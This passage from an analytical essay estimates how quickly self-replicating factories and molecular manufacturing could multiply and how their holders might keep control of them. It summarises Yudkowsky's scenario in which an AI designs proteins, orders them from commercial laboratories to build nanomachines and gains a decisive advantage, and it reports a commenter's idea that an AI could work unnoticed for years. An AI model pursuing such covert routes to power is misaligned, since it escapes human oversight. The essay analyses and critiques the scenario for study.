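Binder estimated this addition for 36 processes. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and its yearly output of metal takes about 62 terajoules to make. After 16 days, as much energy has gone into the metal as into the cell. Adding up all the processes gives a payback time of 10.4 + 154g days, which gets longer as growth speeds up. Since the growth rate can't exceed one divided by the payback time, the limit is the value of g that satisfies

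154g² + 10.4g − 1 = 0

The positive solution is

g = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) ÷ (2 × 154) ≈ 0.054

A growth rate of 0.054 per day gives a doubling time of about 13 days. Allowing for the time to process materials and build the factories lengthens this to 16 days. Ten doublings would then take a little over five months, leaving rivals very little time to respond.

Binder again had Claude estimate the building times, which came to two to three weeks for most plants. As a rough test of slower construction, if every plant took eight months to build, as Tesla's did in Shanghai, and construction used energy evenly throughout, Binder's method would give a doubling time of about 39 days, with four-fifths of the energy going into building factories. Binder also repeated the calculation with the amount of equipment that present factories use and got 32 days, before any delays. The energy supply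 alone therefore seems able to double in a month or so, even if the 16-day figure is too optimistic.

### What the energy estimate leaves out

Growth could be as fast as the energy limit allows only if nothing else were slower, and several things probably are. Binder calculates that even if energy were completely free, an economy that otherwise used today's methods could grow at a continuous rate of only about 1.5 per year. It would double every five and a half months, about ten times as long as the 16 days that the energy system would allow.

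Machine tools provide a simpler check. Machine-tool factories and their suppliers both use machine tools. Counting all the tools used along the supply chain, they currently take 29 days to produce enough output to replace themselves. Even if everything else were free, the stock of machine tools could not double in less than 20 days. Lighter and faster tools might double sooner, but nobody has published a design for them comparable to Binder's solar panel.

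Chips look harder still. In Part 3, Binder notes that advanced chips spend about 90 days in production. A system that doubled every 16 days would grow 49-fold in that time, so each day it would have to start making 49 times as many chips as it needed that day. If AI cut production to 30 days, as Binder assumes it could, the factor would fall to 3.7. But the chip plants and their equipment would also have to double every 16 days. Binder accepts that robots, vehicles and chips may limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are much longer, and says they are harder to analyse from basic physics.

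Parts of the solar design are also still at the laboratory stage. Manufacturers do not make double-layer perovskite cells at commercial scale, though the best laboratory cells convert 28 percent of sunlight into electricity. Researchers have run the battery's iron-based catalyst for only hundreds of hours, and it would have to last a year. Binder's fallback is a simpler catalyst, which would lower the battery's efficiency from about 55 to 50 percent. The cells matter more, because a film that failed after two months of rain would undermine the whole design.

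Raw materials are less of a worry for a holder. The system would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings beyond the world's present power use, but a holder who began with 100 megawatts would reach only about 0.1 terawatts after ten doublings.

### Learning by making more

Factories might also speed up simply because their makers gain experience. On a learning curve, the cost of a product falls by a constant fraction each time the total number ever made doubles:

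cost of the nth unit = cost of the first × n^(−b)

A larger b means faster learning. The idea goes back to Wright's study of aircraft. According to *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024), Wright argued that the labour needed to build a plane fell by 10 to 15 percent with each doubling of total production.

Davidson and Hadshar use such curves to estimate how quickly growth would accelerate. If robots and other machines cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Across the whole economy, costs have halved about once every three doublings of output. Halving costs has taken between one and ten doublings in chemicals, and about 0.2 in computer chips, which they treat as an outlier. They have no trustworthy figure for robots, but think the number of robots will probably double one to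 five times before the growth rate doubles.

That range covers very different futures. The table shows what happens to a system that starts with a doubling time of one year.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time for ten doublings (years) | Doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10 | 1 year |
| 5 | 5.4 | 3 months |
| 3 | 3.9 | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 1.4 | 9 hours |

The last row can't be right, because it has machines doubling far faster than even Binder's best materials would allow with 1,000 kilometres of lines. Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate similarly, calculating that before the Earth ran out of room for robots, doubling times would fall below a day. A learning curve that has held for ten or twenty doublings must still flatten as it approaches the minimum energy needed to make steel or aluminium.

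Using costs to predict growth has another problem. Wright measured hours of labour, and much of industry's later progress also came from saving labour. A factory with free robot labour gains almost nothing from needing fewer workers. It gains from needing less machinery, but the historical trend has been in the opposite direction. Between 1947 and 2017, American industry accumulated enormous experience and made many goods far cheaper, yet by Binder's calculation its maximum rate of self-reproduction fell by more than half. This makes one doubling of output per doubling of growth look very optimistic, though it doesn't show that learning would slow a robot economy, because companies would have different reasons to innovate.

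Economists also disagree about whether producing more causes costs to fall. Costs may instead fall over time because of research elsewhere, while production happens to grow at a steady rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that production usually grows so smoothly that both explanations predict nearly the same costs. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) cites a study of the Second World War, when demand jumped suddenly, which found that raising production did lower prices. Yet a simple time trend predicted costs about as well. If much of the improvement comes with time, it will not speed up in step with a factory that doubles every few months.

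A holder's first few units would benefit even less. The world has already made so many electric motors that a seed and its early copies would add almost nothing to the total. They would gain more experience with new machines that only they used, and an oracle might find some improvements by calculation instead.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) includes a similar effect in its model of humanoid robot numbers: each robot becomes more productive as the total rises. The robots sustain their own growth only if each one, on average, helps make more than one other before it is retired. The researchers had to assume the strength of the effect, because there are no production data yet on how the number of robots affects each one's output.

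### Algae, fruit flies and rats

Living things copy themselves much faster than any factory. Binder notes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar prefer to compare factories with animals that have brains, because a useful replicator must follow complicated instructions. A fruit fly takes a week to grow from egg to adult and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population can double in days. Rats can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable guess for the shortest possible doubling time for robots.

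*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar comparison with fruit flies and gives a reason why industry might double even faster. People can accept a large short-term sacrifice to build something that will allow faster growth later, but evolution can't select for this. A holder could spend two years on a chip plant before making any robots.

These examples show that physical things can double in days. They are much weaker evidence about factories, because organisms don't have to make what factories make. Algae can't generate electricity for other machines, build large rigid structures or send energy over long distances, and rats don't need steel. An industry can grow no faster than the slowest-growing of its essential products.

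Animals also have low closure. A fruit fly in a laboratory eats sugars and proteins that other organisms made. Algae are a fairer comparison, since they build themselves from carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, using sunlight for energy.

Estimates of factory doubling times based on living things depend largely on which organism is chosen. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) explains that either the speed of chemical reactions or the supply of energy can limit how fast a cell copies itself. Optimists cite fruit flies, but a sceptic could as easily cite some bacteria deep in the sea floor, which live on so little energy that they probably take years to double.

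Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) makes this criticism. It accepts that fruit flies prove physical things can double very quickly, but calls the analogy weak evidence and "prone to reference class tennis", in which each side answers one comparison with another. It recommends detailed engineering estimates instead. Researchers would specify a technology, what the AI can do and how much equipment it has, then estimate how long development would take or what resources it would need.

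The essay's examples of success include Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid fuel could in principle carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful cases and that the failures might look far less encouraging. Still, Tsiolkovsky's method could show which fuels would work, and no comparison with birds could have done that.

Binder's solar design was the only public example Epoch AI could find of such work on technology after advanced AI. Critics can check the weight of its film or the life of its catalyst and recalculate the answer, which they can't do with the fruit fly. A similar estimate for robots and chips would have to list every material and machine in their supply chains, including the machines that make those machines. Molecular manufacturing, which might replace many of those supply chains with much smaller machines,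 would need an equally detailed design.

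## Molecular manufacturing as a faster route

A factory made of machine tools, furnaces and chip plants takes a great deal of human labour to start. Molecular manufacturing might avoid most of it. Machines on the scale of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) would build products, including more machines like themselves, by holding reactive molecules in position until they bonded. The first working unit could fit in a test tube, and the machines might then double in number in hours or days. Nobody has built such a system, and scientists have argued for decades over whether anyone can.

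### Drexler's proposal

Ordinary manufacturing handles atoms in bulk, but living cells build things molecule by molecule. A part of the cell called the ribosome reads genetic instructions and links small molecules called amino acids into chains, which fold into proteins. In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) proposed using this machinery to make newly designed proteins that would assemble themselves into simple machines.

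Although chemists at the time could not predict how a natural protein would fold, Drexler argued that engineers could still design new ones, because they only had to understand enough proteins to build something useful. A protein 1,000 amino acids long has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, designers would still have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

Cells also contain many of the parts that a machine needs. Drexler listed natural motors, pumps, cables and clamps, and noted that a single bond between two atoms can act as a bearing. He proposed to build on these parts in stages:

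1. Designers choose the proteins, and bacteria make them.
2. The proteins assemble themselves into machines that hold molecules together where a bond should form.
3. These machines, working in water, build a second generation out of compact, strongly bonded materials instead of folded protein.
4. The second generation works without water, at high or low temperatures, and can make a much wider range of products.

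Drexler expected production on this scale to be fully automatic, so labour costs, including those of making more production equipment, "can approach zero". He also warned that it would be foolish to underestimate the time and effort needed to achieve this.

Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) opens by observing that coal and diamonds, or sand and computer chips, differ in how their atoms are arranged. It describes "assemblers", microscopic robots that would arrange molecules as instructed and could build more assemblers. *Nanosystems* (1992) is more technical and more cautious, and argues for a narrower range of machines. One example is a robot arm 100 nanometres long, made of about 4 million atoms. Freitas and Merkle report that, by Drexler's calculations, the arm might make only one error in 10¹⁵ operations.

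Drexler's preferred design also changed from free-living assemblers to something more like a factory. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), he described a desktop machine that would take in simple molecules containing elements such as carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and silicon. Rows of fixed devices would join these molecules into tiny blocks, and larger devices would join the blocks into products. Each device could specialise in one reaction, which is more efficient than making every assembler do everything.

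A factory would also be easier to supply than a free-living machine, which would have to find its own materials. *grey goo is unlikely*, an essay on the physical obstacles to such machines, points out that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. A desktop factory would receive its ingredients through a pipe. It would also be much less likely to become a runaway replicator, since it could not move.

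### Why small machines could copy themselves quickly

*Nanosystems* relies on a simple scaling law. If a machine of length L moves its parts at speed v, a movement across its own length takes

t = L/v

An arm one metre long, moving at one metre per second, takes a second to move its own length, while an arm 100 nanometres long takes a ten-millionth of a second at the same speed. If each movement also handles a part weighing a fixed fraction of the machine's weight, the time the machine takes to process its own weight shrinks in the same proportion.

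In an example Drexler gave Open Philanthropy, molecules pass through a device at 10 centimetres per second, spaced one nanometre apart, so the device can carry out 0.1 ÷ 10⁻⁹, or 100 million, reactions a second. He reduced this to one million to allow for the larger machinery the factory would also need. At that rate, a metre-sized factory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes.

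The reduced figure has some support from biology, because Drexler's 1981 paper notes that a fast enzyme can complete a reaction in about a millionth of a second. The transport speed has less support. Kinesin, a protein that walks along fibres inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second, each about 8 nanometres long. Drexler's molecules would travel roughly 60,000 times faster.

The estimate also assumes enough energy and cooling. As a rough illustration, suppose the factory weighed one ton and each kilogram of product took 100 megajoules to make. To copy itself in 1,000 seconds, the factory would need 100 megawatts, about a tenth of the output of one of the new Vogtle reactors, and it would have to get rid of a great deal of heat.

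The energy supply would therefore probably set the doubling time. If manufacturing took 100 megajoules per kilogram, a solar film as light as Binder's, at 100 grams per square metre, would need 10 megajoules per square metre to make. If the film averaged 40 watts per square metre over day and night, it would collect that much energy in about three days. Even if new film started collecting immediately, the area could not double in less than about two days. Doubling every hour would require a collector about fifty times lighter. Two days is still much shorter than any doubling time Binder found for conventional factories, but much longer than 17 minutes.

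Molecular manufacturing could help with closure as well as speed, for example by making chips simpler to produce. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that Intel's latest processor used about a third of all non-radioactive elements, many of them to suit the manufacturing process. He thought a molecular factory could make comparable electronics from far fewer materials, such as silicon, carbon and copper. The same machinery could then make motors, frames and chips.

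Errors would also build up less easily than with machine tools, because a molecule either has the right bonds or it doesn't, much like a square on von Neumann's grid. A factory could check each block before using it and reject the bad ones.

### Ordering the first machines by mail

In a 2008 paper on AI and global risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky described how an AI might get from designs to molecular machines without building its own factories. The AI would design proteins and send the corresponding genetic sequences to commercial laboratories, which already make such molecules to order. Someone would receive the parcels and mix the contents. The proteins would form a primitive machine that accepted instructions from outside, and that machine would build the first of a series of increasingly capable machines, each built by the one before.

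In a later version of the scenario, quoted in a comment on titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), the first proteins form an artificial ribosome controlled by sound. Each generation of machines would use stronger materials than the last, until the machines could build almost anything Drexler had proposed.

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that acted for itself, but the holder of an oracle could place the orders just as easily. The human work would shrink from construction to a few purchases and some careful mixing. The hypothetical seed described earlier took 20,000 worker-years, and thousands of people would have had chances to refuse. The molecular route would need perhaps a dozen people, most of whom would think they were filling a routine order.

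The seed could also be tiny. Drexler's arm, with its supports, would weigh about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ grams. If a machine of that weight could copy itself, about 72 doublings would produce a ton of them. Turning one conventional factory into a thousand takes only ten doublings, but at one doubling a day, 72 would still take only about ten weeks.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares updated the case in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They first point out that algae are microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves, and that ribosomes build an enormous variety of machines from coded instructions. They conclude that such machines are clearly possible, at least in protein.

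They then argue that engineers could do much better than evolution. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. This suits evolution, because a small mutation may produce something slightly different and useful, but a designer doesn't need to improve by small accidents. Evolution also can't easily produce a device that is useless until it is finished, such as an arm for placing atoms.

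Yudkowsky and Soares suggest starting with ribosomes. Ribosomes make only protein, but proteins can help make other materials, as they do in bone and wood. Engineered proteins might similarly build the first tools for working with harder substances. Yudkowsky and Soares treat *Nanosystems* as a lower bound on what is possible, and say a superintelligence with such technology could make factories that double every hour.

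They expect a superintelligence to succeed because they think the problem mostly requires thought, with a fairly short period of testing. They argue that with a lead of even a few months, it could use this technology to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Their best guess is that success is within a superintelligence's reach, but they are not certain, and their book's main argument does not depend on it.

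### Fingers, water and diamond

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a ball-shaped carbon molecule. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit, since they would be made of atoms themselves, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

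Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. He said his machines would work in a similar way to enzymes, which hold whole molecules in position and let them react, without gripping each atom. He also complained that Smalley had attacked a device able to make anything. *Engines of Creation* used "universal assembler" in a heading, but also stated that assemblers could not build everything.

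In the exchange that followed in 2003, Smalley raised a better objection. Enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so they can't make many of the materials that industry uses, including steel and silicon. Drexler's machines would have the same limits if they used enzyme-like chemistry, and Smalley asked what chemistry they would use otherwise. Drexler answered that the mature factories would be dry and would guide the molecules mechanically.

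Drexler clearly won the argument about fingers, but he had only calculations to support the chemistry of dry factories. The step from wet machines to dry ones is still one of the least developed parts of the plan. In wet machines, water carries molecules around and turns them until they fit. In 2015 Drexler suggested introducing mechanical transport while the machines were still in solution, then gradually reducing the solvent. But by Open Philanthropy's account, he had not written extensively about this transition.

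The US National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, examined the calculations in 2006. It concluded that researchers could calculate such machines' speeds, error rates and efficiency in theory but could not yet predict them reliably, and it recommended funding experiments to test the theory. Drexler's recent essay *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* calls the recommendations favourable and says they ran counter to federal science politics at the time. The council did treat the idea as a scientific question worth testing, but it did not endorse *Nanosystems* as a reliable engineering plan.

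titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, traced what became of the Nanofactory Collaboration, a small project led by Freitas and Merkle that tried to build with diamond, which is attractive because it is so strong and stiff. The project began in the early 2000s. Its goals were to place atoms mechanically, assemble complex structures and learn to do so in parallel by 2023, and to be selling desktop factories by 2030.

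The first job was to put two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool can't simply let go of an atom, so it has to bond to the carbon, press it onto the surface and break its own bond as it pulls away. The collaboration's simulations showed a version of Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem. Pulling away took more energy if the tool left the carbon behind than if it tore the carbon off again, and even with the best tip, the placement failed four times out of five. The calculations also predicted that two tools would fuse if their loaded tips met.

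A later paper from the project reported that a more advanced simulation placed the carbon correctly every time. titotal found this hard to believe, but was not expert enough in that kind of simulation to rule it out.

Experiments did not settle the matter. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham and a former critic of the idea, led the only experimental team. It gave up on diamond after ten months because the surface was so difficult to work with. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the surface's atoms, and without an image nobody could tell whether a placement had worked. Moriarty's team switched to silicon and used a tip to flip atoms between two positions, which was impressive but did not amount to building a structure.

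Titotal guessed that at the 2023 rate of research, the kind of factory Drexler described was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all. The history of the research is good evidence that the work was hard and had barely started, but weaker evidence about what a serious effort could achieve, since one laboratory tried diamond for less than a year and the project was never fully funded. Titotal's forecast for AI also covered only about a decade and assumed no intelligence explosion. One commenter replied that this avoided the disagreement, because Yudkowsky's scenario is about an AI far more capable than human researchers.

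### Whether anyone could design it in one attempt

Yudkowsky's scenario is fast because the AI needs few experiments. Titotal's main argument against it is that the AI would lack information that no amount of thinking can supply. The equations that govern atoms are far too hard to solve exactly for anything large, so chemists use approximations, and a good simulation can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer. The project's two simulations of the same tool produced opposite results about whether it would work. No calculation about the tool could have shown that the experimenters would not be able to see the surface.

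Ordinary laboratory work adds further delays. People have to order materials, prepare samples, repair equipment and work out why experiments failed. An AI can learn Go by playing a hundred thousand games a minute, but titotal points out that it can't do this with chemistry. Robotic laboratories could speed the work up, but somebody would have to build them first. The builders would also have skills they had not written down, as with the gas laser.

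The most obvious reply is that cells already show that molecular machines can copy themselves in ordinary conditions using common materials. But biology offers no example of a diamond factory, and evolution had billions of years of failed experiments, so the existence of cells doesn't show that anyone could design such machines at the first attempt.

A second reply, in the spirit of Drexler's 1981 paper, is that engineers can choose designs that still work if their predictions are somewhat wrong. For example, suppose a reaction can go right or wrong, and the wrong outcome takes E more energy. Random heat then produces the wrong outcome roughly

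e^(−E/kT)

times as often as the right one, where kT, a measure of thermal energy, is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. Suppose a designer calculates E as 1 electronvolt but is too optimistic by 0.3. The true value of 0.7 still gives only about one mistake in several hundred billion. If the designer had chosen a reaction with a margin of 0.2, the same mistake would have made the wrong outcome the more likely one.

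An oracle that understood its own uncertainty could design everything using only reactions with wide margins. This would compensate well for approximate equations, but much less well for problems the designer doesn't know exist, such as an impurity in the water or an unexpected reaction between two parts.

Experiments can also run in parallel. A laboratory can order hundreds of protein variants and test them together, and an oracle could choose them so that even the failures were informative. But parts of the work must still happen in order, because nobody can test the second generation of machines until the first has built it.

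The number of rounds of experiments affects the schedule much more than the amount of labour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the holder needs four generations of machines, that each takes 20 rounds of design and testing, and that a round takes two weeks. The work would take about three years. A laboratory of 50 people would put in roughly 150 worker-years, less than a hundredth of the 20,000 in the earlier example of a seed.

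If each generation took 200 rounds, the work would last 31 years and take about 1,500 worker-years. The workforce would still be small, but rivals would have three decades to catch up. So even if titotal is right about repeated experiments, molecular manufacturing could greatly reduce the labour of building a seed, but it would lose the speed that makes Yudkowsky's scenario alarming.

Slow work might be enough in some situations. Another commenter on titotal's essay suggested that an AI could accept months or years of work if nobody noticed. A holder could accept the same delay and work openly, in a laboratory that looked much like any other biotechnology company's.

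### What laboratories can build now

Scientists have been able to move single atoms for decades. In 1990 IBM researchers spelled the company's initials by sliding xenon atoms with a fine tip, and in 2003 another team used purely mechanical force to move chosen silicon atoms. Both experiments rearranged atoms on a surface, which is well short of making machines. A tip also works on only one place at a time, which is far too slow for making anything large.

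*Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation* (2021) reports a more promising use of such tips, joining organic molecules on a surface. The surface holds the molecules flat and helps to line them up, which is part of the job that Smalley thought would need fingers. But it also limits the products to thin, flat structures.

Other groups work with molecules in solution. *Site-to-site peptide transport on a molecular platform using a small-molecule robotic arm* (2020) describes an artificial molecule that picks up a short chain of amino acids at one site, swings it to another and releases it. As titotal explains, chemists drive each step of this kind of arm by changing the solution's conditions, such as its acidity. Researchers have also built programmable devices from DNA, some of which join building blocks in a set order.

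*A molecular assembler that produces polymers* (2020) comes closest to Drexler's terminology, but it describes a different kind of machine from his. A polymer is a chain of repeated units, so making one takes much less control than placing different parts at chosen positions in three dimensions. The paper describes the use of molecular machines to drive chemical reactions as practically still at the proof-of-concept stage.

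Protein design has moved much faster. In 1981 it was the first obstacle on Drexler's path, and in 2008 Yudkowsky's scenario still required an AI to solve it. Software can now predict the shapes of most proteins well enough to be useful, and other programs design new proteins. In May 2026 the research institute Biohub released an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026). General AI models can also run the specialised software. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an OpenAI model excelled at carrying out protein-design work.

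In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 received the shapes of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. The company Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9 percent) bound to their targets.

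The result varied greatly between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for one target and only one for another. Specialised models also helped, by supplying the amino-acid sequences and choosing which designs to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a success rate of 19 percent. (The tests were different, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.)

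In a second experiment, the models redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that bind their target. Of the 182 new versions, 70 percent still bound. Changing part of a working protein is easier than inventing a new one, so an oracle might also benefit from starting with natural machinery.

The result matters more for an advice-only AI than the success rate suggests. The model produced designs, and people with ordinary laboratory skills turned some of them into molecules that worked as designed. This is a small version of the first step in Yudkowsky's scenario, carried out through a commercial laboratory.

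### From binding to a programmable factory

Sticking to a target is a much simpler job for a protein than building something. oaoage notes that researchers would still have to test whether OpenAI's proteins stick only to their targets, stay stable and have the intended biological effect. A part in a molecular factory would also have to let go at the right moment, often millions of times. The table compares what a factory would need with the closest thing that exists.

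| What the factory must do | Closest existing example | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a chosen molecule | AI-designed binding proteins | Release on command |
| Move it and put it down | Small-molecule arm | Speed, and many possible positions |
| Follow a program | Ribosomes and some DNA devices | Programs for materials other than protein or DNA |
| Form a bond at a chosen place | Probe tips on a surface | Three-dimensional products, made in bulk |
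| Build with hard materials | Enzymes that help to make bone and wood | Diamond, metals and electronics |
| Copy the whole system | Living cells | Any artificial example |

No single artificial device does more than a small part of this list, and combining the parts is a separate problem. A ribosome contains more than 50 different proteins. If a new machine needed 50 proteins and each design had a 10.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all 50 would work at the first attempt would be 0.109⁵⁰, or about one in 10⁴⁸.

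Parallel testing would make that much less hopeless. If the holder ordered 100 designs for each of the 50 parts, or 5,000 in total, the chance of getting at least one working design for every part would be better than 99.9 percent. This assumes that the designs succeed or fail independently, that someone can test each part alone, that every part is as easy to design as OpenAI's average target, and that parts which work alone will work together. The last assumption is the least safe, because 50 proteins have 1,225 possible pairs, and any pair might stick together when it shouldn't.

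Better AI could raise the success rate considerably. General-purpose models quickly matched the best specialised programs, so motors and enzymes may not stay out of reach for long. But OpenAI's models were still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, according to oaoage, and designing self-assembling machines would constantly require this.

Drexler's first goal is a protein-based printer working in solution. Tiny light-controlled motors would move its head in steps of about a nanometre. The head would remove a chemical cap from each chosen spot on the surface, and a building block drifting past would attach there. This seems a sensible next target because the head would never have to pick anything up. But the printer would not be stiff enough to place small molecules accurately, so it would have to make better tools before it could make hard materials.

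Drexler argues in a recent essay that AI has "unblocked" this path after 40 years of disappointing progress in protein design. He still describes a long development process that starts with engineering whole systems of proteins and continues through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to determine the speed of progress. He is more optimistic than titotal, who puts more weight on experiments, but his account doesn't support the idea that one order of proteins would be enough.

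Drexler also thinks these prospects matter less than they might seem, because more ordinary advances in robotics and automated production lead in broadly the same direction. Conventional machines might double in a year or two, so an oracle's holder would be unwise to wait for molecular manufacturing. But a laboratory of 50 people costs very little compared with a full-sized seed, so a well-funded holder could easily try both.

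## Keeping command of machines that copy themselves

The last of the five premises is that the holder stays in command as the machines multiply. The holder would need to be able to start them, tell them what to make, limit their number and stop them. A holder who can do all of this with the seed may not be able to do it with the thousandth copy, because a fault in one machine can spread to every machine it builds.

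Much of the thinking about this problem comes from molecular manufacturing, where a mistake could multiply fastest. In 1999 and 2000 the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, drew up voluntary guidelines with help from Freitas, Merkle and many others. As Freitas and Merkle describe them, the guidelines rule out any artificial replicator that could copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They also recommend built-in safeguards, such as dependence on outside signals or artificial ingredients, programmed termination dates and a record of every replication. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines "a bit too cautious" but easy to relax later. Most of the safeguards would also suit a large conventional factory.

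### Sending the instructions from outside

Von Neumann's machine gives each copy a full plan. The plan's holder could instead keep it on a central computer, which would send instructions one step at a time to many simple constructors that carry out each step without storing it. Freitas and Merkle call this the broadcast architecture. They consider it inherently safe because the constructors can't act alone, and the holder can stop them by ending the transmission.

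A cell's nucleus similarly sends chemical copies of genes to as many as ten million ribosomes. In one experiment that Freitas and Merkle cite, researchers blocked the copies of the gene for a single protein and cut that protein's production by 98 percent.

The machines must stop if they lose contact with the people controlling them. The rules of BattleBots, a televised contest between fighting robots, required every robot to cut power to its motors and weapons within one second of losing its signal. Some factory equipment would need to shut down more slowly, since metal could solidify inside a furnace that suddenly lost power.

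Broadcasting works best for identical machines that do the same thing at once, such as molecular constructors in a sealed container. Large factories on different sites would have different faults, so each would need its own instructions. They could also easily store the plan. The NASA team estimated that describing its lunar factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. A factory's computers could record the broadcast instructions and replay them, and an autonomous AI in the plant could write new ones.

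Someone else might also send the machines orders. The Foresight guidelines recommend encrypting the orders, which would stop an outsider without the key, but anyone who stole the key could command every machine at once.

In *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (1982), von Tiesenhausen, who had been part of the NASA team, proposed a compromise for large factories in which the first factory would keep the master plan and the supervisory program and give its copies only the subordinate programs. The first factory would stop growth when the system reached its planned capacity, and reprogram any copy that had developed an error. The holder would then have to control only the first factory closely, but losing it could mean losing command of them all. Von Tiesenhausen left open how much people should intervene, and at what points.

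### Leaving out something the machines need

Another safeguard is to design the factory so that it can't make one thing it needs. Freitas and Merkle give the example of gut bacteria that researchers engineered to lack the gene for making thymidine, which cells need to build DNA. The bacteria survive in the gut, where thymidine is available, but die within 72 hours outside it.

What the holder can stop depends on which ingredient they withhold. Freitas and Merkle designed a molecular assembler that needs 30 atoms each of silicon and tin to make the tool tips for a copy of itself. It needs neither element to make products from carbon and hydrogen, so without them it could still make those products but couldn't copy itself.

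Withholding chips from a conventional factory would have a similar effect. The system could not build more factories once its stock of chips ran out, but the existing ones would keep working. If a tenth of their chips failed each year, half would still work after about six and a half years. Stopping production quickly would require control over something the factories constantly use up, such as electricity or raw material.

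People could stop a factory by withholding the supplies it imports, but this safeguard conflicts with closure. Each import that the factory starts making for itself saves human labour but also removes a supply line that people could cut, and a fully closed factory would have none left.

The conflict is less severe if the import takes little work to provide. Suppose each new factory needed one gram of a catalyst that only the holder could make. A thousand factories would need a kilogram, which would take almost no labour to supply. But a kilogram is easy to steal, and if the holder delivered it all at once, the system could complete all ten doublings without another delivery. The holder would have to release each gram separately. The holder would also have to be sure that no factory could make the catalyst or work without it, which is hard to guarantee when the factories are designed to make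 almost anything.

*Approaches to limiting self-replication* (Sitaker, 2016) suggests requiring a person to finish each copy, for example by installing a fuse. If each factory had 10,000 machines and each machine's fuse took a minute to fit, fitting the fuses for a thousand factories would take only about 80 worker-years. But a robot that can assemble a gearbox can probably fit a fuse, so the holder would also have to keep the fuses out of its reach.

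Sitaker's other proposal is to use two types of robot that can each build only the other type. The holder could use either type to make any number of the other, but growth would be exponential only if both types had their programs and materials at the same time.

### Errors that pass from copy to copy

A copying error might make a machine ignore its limits. If its copies inherited the error, they could multiply faster than the machines that still followed their limits. Freitas and Merkle explain that evolution requires multiplication, heredity and variation. A self-replicating system has the first two by design, so its builders have to suppress variation.

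Stored instructions are fairly easy to copy without variation. A commenter on *Nature abhors an immutable replicator usually*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that error-correcting codes can make copying mistakes negligible with very little overhead. These codes add redundant information, so a computer can reconstruct the original even if much of the message is damaged.

A new machine could also calculate a checksum, a short number derived from its instructions, and not start if the number was wrong. A random error would go undetected by a well-designed 128-bit checksum about once in 3 × 10³⁸ times. The Foresight guidelines add encryption that scrambles the whole blueprint if any part changes, so an error makes the blueprint unusable instead of producing a slightly different machine.

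None of this would catch a physical fault that copies itself. Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, pointed out that a badly made robot arm might build arms with the same defect, even from a perfect blueprint. Yudkowsky compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. Broadcasting the instructions wouldn't help either, because the fault would be in the machine that receives them.

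An inspector could also miss a gradual change by comparing each copy only with its parent. Suppose every generation makes a shaft 2 micrometres thicker than the last, and the inspector rejects differences greater than 5 micrometres. Every shaft will pass, and after ten generations the error will be 20 micrometres. An inspector who compares each shaft with the original design would catch the error in the third generation. That comparison requires an accurate gauge that the factories didn't make themselves, which could be another import worth keeping.

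Making more copies also makes a fault more likely. Suppose one copy in a billion has a fault that its own copies inherit. A system of a thousand factories would almost certainly never have such a fault. But building a ton of molecular machines the size of Drexler's arm would take about 5 × 10²¹ copies, and trillions of those would start with one.

Most faulty copies would probably not work. Organisms tolerate small changes because they evolved, whereas Freitas and Merkle expect a machine designed by people to break more easily. That fragility helps people keep control of the machines, but it conflicts with the need for the factory to run without them. A factory that can work around faults will run more reliably, but it will also be more likely to survive a mutation.

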